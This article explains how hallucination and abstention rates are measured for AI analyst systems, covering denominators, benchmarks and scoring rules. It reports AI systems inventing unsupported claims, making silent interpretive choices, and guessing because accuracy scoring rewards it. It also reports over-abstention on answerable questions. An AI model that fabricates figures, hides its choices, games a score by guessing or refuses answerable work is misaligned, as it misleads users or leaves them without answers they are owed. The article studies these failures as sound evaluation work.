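# Measuring hallucination and abstention rates in AI analysis systems

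## AI analysts, hallucination and abstention

An AI analyst is a system in which a language model answers analytical questions using data, documents or the outputs of software tools. For example, a manager might ask "How did first-quarter revenue compare with last year's, and why did it change?" and get back a paragraph with figures, often without seeing the database query behind them. Some companies build these systems for their own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that lets OpenAI's employees query roughly 70,000 datasets. Other systems serve customers. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that answer cryptocurrency investors' questions using market-data services, web searches and documents, where a single question may trigger 10 to 20 tool calls.

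Two rates describe how far a user can rely on an AI analyst. The hallucination rate is how often it gives an answer or claim that is false or that the evidence available to it does not support. The abstention rate is how often it declines to answer. Studies divide by different totals, so two rates with the same name may not be comparable. Lowering the hallucination rate can raise the abstention rate, since a system can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. Anyone who adds a safeguard against false answers therefore has to track both.

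### From the question to the answer

In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a question like the manager's revenue question to an internal system at a large online marketplace. That system was an agent, meaning that the language model chose and ran tools over several steps, and an error can enter at each step.

The system must first interpret the request, for example by deciding whether "revenue" means the amount before or after refunds. Often the wording doesn't make this clear, and the model chooses a reading anyway. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) call this a silent choice if the model doesn't tell the user. (Text-to-SQL systems turn a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.) In their example from a film-rental database, one film costs $6 for two days and another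 costs $6 for six days. The average rental price per day is $2.00 if the model averages the two daily prices, but $1.50 if it divides the average price by the average rental period. Both answers are correct under some reading of the question. They illustrate the possible consequences with an influential economics study of public debt, which averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so that a country with one high-debt year counted as much as a country with many. The study found that high-debt countries grew by −0.1% a year, but the figure was 2.2% with corrected data and every year counted equally. *PublicAgent* (2025) points out that an ambiguity in the question can carry through every later stage of the analysis.

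An AI analyst next has to choose a source or tool. Large companies keep many similar tables. One OpenAI employee complained of the company's user tables that "some include logged-out users, some don't". In the run that Kolli and colleagues describe, the marketplace's agent picked a plausible revenue table instead of the one the finance experts had prescribed. Its headline figures were within a fraction of a percent of the expected ones, so nobody reading the final answer would have noticed.

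The model then writes a query, and mistakes at this step are technical and easy to miss. If rows in the revenue table each match several rows in a second table, joining the two repeats the revenue rows. The query still runs, but the sum counts the same money more than once. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, records a subtler case in which the agent took a simple average of unit prices instead of the revenue-weighted average the task called for, and so drew misleading conclusions about which sales channels were profitable.

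The agent must then interpret the result, and it can get this wrong even when the calculation is correct. *DAComp* also describes an agent that did every calculation properly but failed to draw a meaningful conclusion from the numbers. In the revenue example, the query output might show fewer projects at a higher price each, and the agent might mistake the rise in revenue for a rise in demand. Conflicting outputs also cause problems at this stage. Eswaran and colleagues show a response that listed a token's record price as $0.195 without mentioning that another tool had returned $0.1812.

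Last, the model writes the answer, and it can add claims that the query results don't support. After seeing a table of rising revenue figures, it can easily write "Revenue rose because of the spring campaign" even if no query retrieved data about the campaign. Kolli and colleagues list such unsupported causal claims among the failures specific to analytics.

All of these errors produce the same kind of fluent paragraph. Xu, Lin and Ma observe that a crashed query is comparatively safe because the user can see that it crashed. An evaluator needs the trace, a log of the tool calls, queries and outputs that led to an answer, to find out where a bad one came from.

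### False claims and unsupported claims

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) acknowledge in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* before offering their own definition. Most of the disagreement concerns faithfulness and factuality, which are easily confused. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes them most clearly. Faithfulness is consistency with the source the system received, while factuality is agreement with the real world, and an output can lack either or both.

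A case from OpenAI's data agent shows how an answer's faithfulness to its source can differ from its truth. An employee asked why use of connectors, a ChatGPT feature, had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025, after which the old log undercounted usage. If a less thorough agent had read only the old log and replied that usage fell, every figure in its answer would match the log, but the answer would be false because the log was wrong. If that agent had instead guessed from the same log that the logging was broken, its answer would be true but unsupported by anything it had retrieved.

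An evaluator who compares answers with the retrieved data would pass the false report of a decline and fail the lucky guess, while one who knew the real usage figures would do the opposite. The definition of hallucination used here covers both, because the false report misleads the reader and the guess gives no reason to trust the next one. Individual studies usually measure something narrower. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, argues that the definition should not depend on factuality, since a model that repeats a fact from its training data has not hallucinated merely because the world has changed. It separates intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the input or lacks support in it, from extrinsic hallucination, which is inconsistent with the training data. By contrast, Norman and colleagues count any unqualified statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect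 or unverified. "Unverified" includes statements whose cited source is not enough to confirm them, so a true sentence with a poor citation counts as a hallucination.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while checking faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. The paper also warns that a comparison across hallucination benchmarks is partly a comparison of how they define hallucination.

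An AI analyst's trace contains the evidence for its claims, so whether a claim is supported is easier to check than whether it is correct. Eswaran and colleagues classify a claim as exact if it appears directly in a tool's output, derived if it follows from the outputs by aggregation or simple reasoning, and fabricated if no output supports it. In the manager's answer, the revenue total would be exact, the year-on-year percentage derived, and the remark about the spring campaign fabricated. But a fabricated claim may still be true (the campaign may really have worked), and an exact claim may come from the wrong table. A low rate of unsupported claims is therefore weak evidence that the manager got the right number.

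When a system silently chooses one reading of an ambiguous question, its answer fits neither category well. The answer "$2.00 per day" is true and well supported on one reading of the question and wrong on the other, and checks for incorrect SQL will pass it. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether the evaluator accepts one reading or several, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a published rate.

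### Declining to answer

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and adds that in practice it covers a spectrum of behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as abstention if it refrains from answering the question directly, which it may do by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or pointing to what makes the question unanswerable. One example is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight, which is needed to work out the amount.

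An AI analyst can abstain by refusing outright, for instance because the user has no permission to see the table, by asking for clarification ("Do you mean revenue before or after refunds?"), or by reporting that the evidence is insufficient ("The database has no record of marketing spending"). Which response helps depends on what is missing. *ABISS* (2026), a test of text-to-SQL systems in conversation, calls a question ambiguous if it translates into two or more queries that are not equivalent, and unanswerable if no query can fulfil it. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" might mean the last semester or the last academic year, and the user can say which. If the database lacks a column that the question needs, clarification won't help, and the useful reply is to say what data is missing.

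Products handle ambiguous questions differently. Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, gives "What was the best product last year?" as an example of a vague question, and its Cortex Analyst runs questions through a classifier before trying to answer them. According to Xu, Lin and Ma, Cortex Analyst rejects any marked ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if its authors have instructed it to. OpenAI's agent also asks, but if nobody replies it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about growth with no dates.

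An answer that states a default, or one that gives both $2.00 and $1.50 and explains the difference, could be classed as either an answer or an abstention. Wen and colleagues list "multiple perspectives without expressing preference" among the standard expressions of abstention, while Xu, Lin and Ma count giving both readings of an open question as a success. The same response could therefore raise the abstention rate in one study and the accuracy in another. In what follows, abstention means declining to answer, which includes asking for clarification or reporting insufficient evidence. A response that answers under each reading counts as an answer.

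Too little abstention causes obvious harm, such as a dog getting the wrong dose or a company acting on a revenue figure that nobody could have computed from its data. The harm from too much abstention is easier to overlook. As Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) remark in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a system that refuses every question makes no mistakes and is useless. Managers go back to asking colleagues well before a system refuses everything. An answerable item is a test question that the supplied evidence is sufficient to answer, and evaluators call declining one a false abstention. Abstaining is the correct response to an unanswerable item.

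Excessive abstention can also make a system look better than it is, because an agent that states fewer figures has fewer chances to state a wrong one. Kolli and colleagues warn against mistaking this for safety: "Silence is not reliability." *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, suggests what it calls constructive abstention, in which the model declines to answer but tells the user how to find reliable information. For an AI analyst, that might mean naming the missing table and the team that owns it.

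### Gates, judges and kinds of test

Developers who do not trust the model to abstain when it should often add a gate, a check that can block the model's answer, return it for revision or replace it before the user sees it. Terven and colleagues train a separate selector to estimate the probability that a candidate answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if that probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise shows "IDK". Other gates follow fixed rules. A semantic layer, for example, is a set of approved business definitions that all queries must pass through. If a query refers to a concept outside those definitions, the software returns an error instead of a plausible wrong answer. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes this as abstention built into the structure of the system. The gate in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*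 (2026) similarly makes a plain question-answering system abstain when evidence is absent.

Testing whether a gate helps requires a judge, which is a person, program or language model that marks each answer as right, wrong, unsupported or abstained. Xu, Lin and Ma judge accuracy with a program that runs each query and compares the result with a reference result. They use a language model to decide whether the accompanying explanation mentions that there was a choice. Kirichenko and colleagues also use a language model to decide whether a response is an abstention. Eswaran and colleagues had people who know crypto markets look for recurring kinds of error.

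The answers can come from three sources. On the live path, a language model generates them during the test. OpenAI tests its data agent this way. It sends a question to the agent's query generator, runs the resulting SQL and compares the output with the result of a query that a person wrote in advance. On the scripted path, fixed rules, templates or mock responses stand in for the model. A developer might write the sentence "Revenue rose 40%", pair it with a table that shows a rise of 4%, and confirm that the gate blocks it. Such a test takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it has limits as a measure of hallucination. A replay uses recorded outputs from an earlier model run. Terven and colleagues do something close to this when they give several selectors the same set of candidate answers, so that any difference in outcome comes from the selectors. Xu, Lin and Ma publish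 their models' responses with a package that recomputes every number in the paper without calling a model again.

People often describe a live test as having an "LLM (large language model) in the loop". The phrase is ambiguous, because the model might only grade answers that a script supplies. Here it means that the model produces the answers being tested. A test in which a model only grades answers is not live.

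Developers usually want such a test to measure the hallucination delta, which is the hallucination rate of a comparison system minus the rate of the system with the safeguard, on the same items. A positive delta means that the system with the safeguard hallucinated less. A gate that blocked every answer would also produce a positive delta, so the abstention rate needs to be reported with it.

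## How the rates are calculated

A hallucination delta is the difference between two fractions, so its size depends on which denominator the evaluator uses. The same answers from the same system can produce a figure of 26% or 70%.

### The outcome table

Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions to an AI analyst, 70 of them answerable and 30 unanswerable. The system can answer an answerable item rightly, answer it wrongly or abstain. On an unanswerable item it can only answer or abstain, and any answer counts as wrong, even a lucky guess. With invented results, the outcomes look like this:

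| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable items | R = 50 | W = 14 | A = 6 | 70 |
| Unanswerable items | none possible | U = 12 | D = 18 | 30 |

Every rate in common use comes from these five counts. N stands for the number of all items, here 100.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all items | (W + U) / N | 26 / 100 = 26% |
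| Answered-error rate (selective risk) | (W + U) / (R + W + U) | 26 / 76 = 34% |
| Wrong answers over answerable items not answered correctly | W / (W + A) | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Answers on unanswerable items | U / (U + D) | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| Coverage | (R + W + U) / N | 76 / 100 = 76% |
| False abstention rate | A / (R + W + A) | 6 / 70 = 9% |
| Correct abstention rate | D / (U + D) | 18 / 30 = 60% |

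Researchers have published versions of each of the first four as "the hallucination rate". A manager judging a single answer needs the answered-error rate, which gives a 34% chance that the answer is wrong. Someone who has to correct the system's mistakes cares more about the rate of wrong answers over all items, because 100 questions will produce 26 wrong answers. The 70% figure means that when the system fails to find a right answer that exists, it usually guesses. The 40% figure is how often it answers when the data are missing. Multiplying coverage (76% of items answered) by the answered-error rate (34%) gives the share of all items answered wrongly (26%).

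The first two rates also depend on how many unanswerable items the evaluator included. If only 5 questions in 100 were unanswerable and the system behaved the same way on each kind, wrong answers would fall from 26% to 21% of all items, and the answered-error rate would fall from 34% to 24%. The 70% and 40% figures would not change, because each comes from one row of the table. A developer who wants to predict error rates in daily use therefore needs to know roughly how often users ask questions the data can't answer.

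The choice of denominator matters even more when the evaluator tests a safeguard. Suppose a gate blocks half of all answers at random. On average it leaves 25 right answers, 7 wrong answers on answerable items and 6 answers on unanswerable items. Wrong answers fall from 26% to 13% of all items, and answers on unanswerable items fall from 40% to 20%. Wrong answers on answerable items, as a share of the answerable items not answered correctly, fall from 70% to 16%. This drop is the steepest because every right answer the gate blocks also increases the denominator. Only the answered-error rate stays the same, at 34%, because the gate blocks right and wrong answers at the same rate. With any of the other three measures, the developer could report a large improvement even though the gate is no better than chance at picking out wrong answers and raises false abstentions from 9% to 54% of answerable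 items.

The answered-error rate still needs coverage beside it, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores zero.

### Which studies divide by what

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, including those the model didn't answer. The paper tests a prompting method called chain-of-self-questioning. The model lists the information it needs, scores its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. When the models had to reason first and always pick an option, they were wrong on 13.1% of questions on average. With self-questioning and a threshold of 0.90, they answered 87.6% of questions and were wrong on 8.9% of all questions.

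By that count, the method removed about a third of the hallucinations. Şenol also reports the answered-error rate, which fell by about a fifth, from 13.1% to 10.3%. This drop is smaller because part of the first improvement came from answering fewer questions. Right answers also fell, from 86.9% of all questions to about 79%, so the models lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. Şenol classified 69% of the abstentions as "lost value", which is consistent with that ratio. Whether the trade was worth making depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

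*Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) divides by answered queries only. The system it tests retrieves documents, drafts an answer and passes it to a verifier, a second model that labels the answer verified, unsupported or abstained. Krishnan compared one verifier with a pair of them on 25 harmless queries. Ten of these were worded like attacks on the system, such as "What is a prompt injection attack and how does it work?" With either arrangement, the system replied to all ten that it didn't have enough information. The single verifier labelled those replies abstentions, and the pair labelled them unsupported. The single-verifier system therefore scored 0% for hallucination and 40% for abstention, while the two-verifier system scored 40% and 0% for the same ten refusals.

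Krishnan rightly calls this a labelling artefact, but it may affect more of the results than the paper acknowledges. The paper's main result is that a full system, with paired verifiers, web search and adjustable thresholds, cut abstention from 40% to 2%. The full system also has a reported hallucination rate of 40%. Its figures come from 50 queries, half of them deliberate attacks, while the baseline's come from only the 25 harmless ones. Some of the fall in abstention may be refusals that were given a different label.

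The same study shows that evaluators can disagree about the table's rows, which separate answerable from unanswerable questions, as well as its columns. Krishnan counts 15 ordinary questions as answerable, but the system's document library covers only eight of them. The other seven, such as how to bake cookies, test abstention and are unanswerable by the definition used here. The baseline declined only the ten attack-like queries, so it must have answered all seven, presumably using information from the model's training. An evaluator who checks only factuality would see no problem with that, but one who checks faithfulness would count up to seven hallucinations in 15 answers.

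Jung and Gonen (2026) use only unanswerable items in *PHANTOMBENCH*, so they don't have to determine which items are answerable. They built more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They then discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model doesn't abstain, since nothing true can be reported about an invented concept.

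Across six small open models, that rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On average, the models hallucinated on 16.2% of queries when the prompt asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% when it asked what the concept meant. For an AI analyst, the equivalent of the second prompt would be "What was our churn in the Lisbon office?" when the company has no Lisbon office, because the question presupposes that the office exists.

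This rate can't be used to distinguish a model that recognises an invented term from one that declines everything unfamiliar, because the denominator contains no answerable items. Jung and Gonen checked this by asking about real concepts too, and found that models that abstained more on the invented ones also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Part of a low score on this benchmark is therefore due to general caution, and an evaluator needs the false abstention rate to know how much.

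### AA-Omniscience and the accurate model with a high rate

The most widely reported figures of this kind come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the firm's benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without documents or tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because the question required one decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect.

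The benchmark's hallucination rate divides incorrect answers by everything that wasn't fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the version that gave 70% in the example, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions. A third measure, the Omniscience Index, is calculated by subtracting incorrect answers from correct ones, dividing by all questions and multiplying by 100. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers it by as much as a correct answer raises it.

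According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. It also renamed the index the Net Score. Scores on version 1.1 are not directly comparable with scores on the earlier version.

On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46. The Net Score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 22% of all questions. It failed to give a fully correct answer on 32%, and 22 out of 32 is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Fewer than one in four of the answers it gave were wrong, though a reader who sees only the hallucination rate could easily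 think that two in three were.

The most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate because the denominator contains only the questions it did not answer correctly. The more questions a model gets right, the fewer the rate covers. On the older question set, Jackson and colleagues give Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the same set, so it answered about 24% wrongly. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high, although it gave about four times as many right answers and almost the same number of wrong ones.

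Fable 5.1's high hallucination rate comes partly from a greater readiness to answer. It attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older set, although the prompt told it to abstain when unsure. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Multiplying out the rates shows that Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly and 1.8 points more incorrectly. Artificial Analysis therefore found the two models level on the index, even though the published hallucination rate rose by nine points.

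Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and gave partial answers or none on the rest. Compared with Fable 5.1, a user would get about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The hallucination rate reflects this difference, but not in a form that a user can apply to the answers on the screen.

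The lowest rate can be just as misleading, because a model that knows little can achieve it by hardly ever guessing. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate on the November board, 4%, but was not among the top three on Net Score, so it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

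Unlike an AI analyst, the models tested in AA-Omniscience have no evidence to consult. "Answerable" can therefore only mean that a right answer exists somewhere in the world, and the benchmark is designed to encourage models to abstain when they don't know it. An analyst may do much better if it has access to the right table, or much worse if it picks the wrong one. The benchmark is useful here for its method of calculating rates and as a measure of how readily a model guesses, but its percentages don't predict how a system that queries a database will perform.

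### Equal knowledge, unequal rates

Comparing two models that know about the same amount makes the role of abstention easier to see. *KGHaluBench* asks models for an overview of about 200 words on a randomly chosen person, place or thing, with three specific facts included. A first filter checks whether the response broadly matches a reference description of the subject, and sorts it as aligned, hallucinated or abstained. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both produced aligned responses 38.80% of the time. (This is a measure of whether the model recognised the subject, and is looser than accuracy.)

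| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned responses | 38.80% | 38.80% | 0 |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% | 29 |
| Hallucinated, of all responses | 30.00% | 58.67% | 29 |
| Hallucinated, of responses that did not abstain | 43.64% | 60.21% | 17 |
| Hallucinated, of responses that were not aligned | 49% | 96% | 47 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's figures, using the kind of denominator that AA-Omniscience uses. When neither model recognised the subject, Llama abstained about half the time and Gemma almost never did. That difference produces a gap of 17, 29 or 47 points between their hallucination rates, depending on the denominator. Llama hallucinated less by all three measures, but someone who had set a target in advance, such as a 20-point reduction, would meet it with two of the denominators and miss it with the third.

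Dividing by the number of items a system did not get right gives a fair comparison when both systems get the same share right, as these do on the first filter, because the denominators match. A safeguard usually changes the number of right answers, so the denominators seldom match when a developer compares a system with and without one, which is the comparison developers most want to make.

### Counting answers or counting claims

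All of the rates so far count each answer once. The answers of an AI analyst are often longer than that suits. A report might contain 20 separate claims, and an evaluator can ask what share of claims is wrong or what share of reports contains at least one wrong claim. If each of n claims is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

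If a report makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that the report contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The same system therefore has a hallucination rate of 2% per claim and 33% per report. To reduce the share of reports with errors to 5%, the developer would have to cut the error rate per claim to about 0.26%.

Errors in an analyst's report are seldom independent. If the system reads revenue from the wrong table, the total, the growth rate and the comparison between regions may all be wrong. If each report contains 20 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of reports with an error depends on how the wrong claims are distributed. It ranges from 2%, when a shared cause makes all 20 claims wrong in each affected report, to 40%, when no report has more than one wrong claim. Evaluators therefore have to measure the report-level rate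 directly instead of calculating it from the claim-level rate.

*KGHaluBench* has data on both whole responses and individual facts. Responses that pass its first filter go on to a second check, which marks each of the three requested facts as right or wrong and counts a missing fact as wrong. Among the larger commercial models, 39.74% of responses had one wrong fact and 19.09% had two or three. So between 26% and 32% of the individual facts were wrong, but about 59% of the responses contained at least one wrong fact. An evaluator who counted missing facts separately from false statements would report a lower rate from the same responses.

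Claim-level rates are also easier to improve without making the system any better. A report with one false claim among 20 has a rate of 5%. If the system also restates 20 correct figures from the table, the rate drops to 2.5%, but the false claim is still there. Conversely, if a gate that deletes sentences removes ten true claims and misses the false one, the claim-level rate rises to 10%, while the report-level rate stays the same. An evaluator who counts claims should therefore also publish the number of claims per report, with and without the safeguard.

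Counting by report treats a misspelled street name and an invented revenue total alike, since either makes the report faulty. Evaluators can avoid this by counting only errors that matter. In its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains any "material" hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Grading the whole document makes sense when a client will rely on all of it, but the result then depends on what the judges consider material. The manager's revenue report would fail for a wrong total but not for a wrong date in a footnote, and the evaluator has to decide which errors are material before seeing the answers.

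## How scoring rules reward answering or abstaining

To rank systems, evaluators usually combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. The most common score is accuracy, which gives no credit for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist, because developers build models to do well on tests, and on most tests a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

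### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a system's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining has a score of zero. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. This is true however the system finds its answers, including by searching a database. If an analyst's query for March revenue fails, an invented figure has a small chance of earning the point, while reporting the failure earns nothing.

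The argument assumes that abstaining never earns credit, but some tests include unanswerable items and mark abstention on them as correct. Abstaining then has an expected score of q, the probability that the item is unanswerable, and answering has a higher expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds q. This weakens the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it, because even a poor guess can have a higher expected score than abstaining when the item is very probably answerable.

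Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the exam-style tests GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an abstention may score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and they also mention less prominent tests that accept "I don't know" as a correct answer.

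OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect with two of the company's models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would have reversed the ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum, so accuracy was never meant to be the only measure.

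The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the grading rule, but it does not show that real models learned to guess because of benchmarks. OpenAI released the more cautious model even though its accuracy was slightly lower, so developers do not always choose the model with the highest accuracy.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of an answer is then

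p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if p exceeds t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the system should abstain. With an 80% chance, the expected score is +0.2, so it should answer. Accuracy corresponds to t = 0, and Artificial Analysis' Net Score, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to t = 0.5.

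Inverting the formula gives a threshold t of L/(1 + L) for a penalty of L. If a wrong revenue figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.9. Şenol's self-questioning method lost about two right answers for each wrong one it avoided. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, which means a threshold above two thirds.

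Someone still has to choose the threshold t, and no single value suits every use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Their 2025 paper calls a penalty based on real harm impractical, because the harm depends on the application and its users. It suggests that even arbitrary or random thresholds are acceptable if the instructions state them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which can test every system at several thresholds. It is less useful to the developer of an AI analyst, because users rarely state a threshold, as the 2026 paper concedes. The developer would have to pick one for each kind of question, presumably a higher one for a figure in the published accounts than for a rough estimate in a meeting.

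### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The 2026 paper tests the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, the mean score without and with the rule in the prompt was:

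| | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The models responded to the size of the penalty, but they overestimated their chances of being right and did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

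Qwen3-14B, the smaller model that Terven and colleagues tested, did worse. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 in the prompt, it answered 79.4% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 42.9% of its answers were wrong. A model that correctly judged its chance of being right would have been wrong on at most 35% of its answers at the lower threshold and 15% at the higher one.

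Kalai and colleagues also examined how the scoring rule affects a developer's decision to adopt a safeguard. In their safeguard, the model answers twice, then checks whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. With no scoring rule stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

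When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the safeguard no longer abstained but chose the better of the two answers, so that result is weaker support for abstention than it looks.

### Comparing systems at equal coverage

Most systems that abstain compare a confidence score with a threshold, and the developer can move that threshold. A lower answered-error rate may therefore mean only that the system answers fewer questions. A risk–coverage curve shows this by plotting the answered-error rate, or risk, at each level of coverage. To draw one, the evaluator ranks all the answers by confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on. The curve starts low and rises with coverage if confidence is a good guide to correctness, and it is flat if the system abstains at random.

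Terven and colleagues' results include a clear example of movement along one curve. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a confidence score. When they filtered on the raw score, at the same two thresholds, the system answered 71.0% of TriviaQA questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. They then calibrated the score by adjusting it to match how often the model had been right on 500 other questions. Coverage dropped to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%. Calibration left the ranking of the answers unchanged, so the system had become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

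Their trained selector did change the ranking. This table compares it with the calibrated filter at each threshold:

| Threshold | System | Coverage | Answered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Calibrated filter | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.65 | Trained selector | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | Calibrated filter | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Trained selector | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The filter appears perfect at a threshold of 0.85, but it answered only two of 2,000 questions. At 0.65, the two systems answered almost the same share, so the seven-point difference is due to better selection. The paper's headline figures average the two thresholds and show coverage rising from 20.2% to 30.9% and errors falling from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly all of the rise in coverage comes from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter answered almost no questions.

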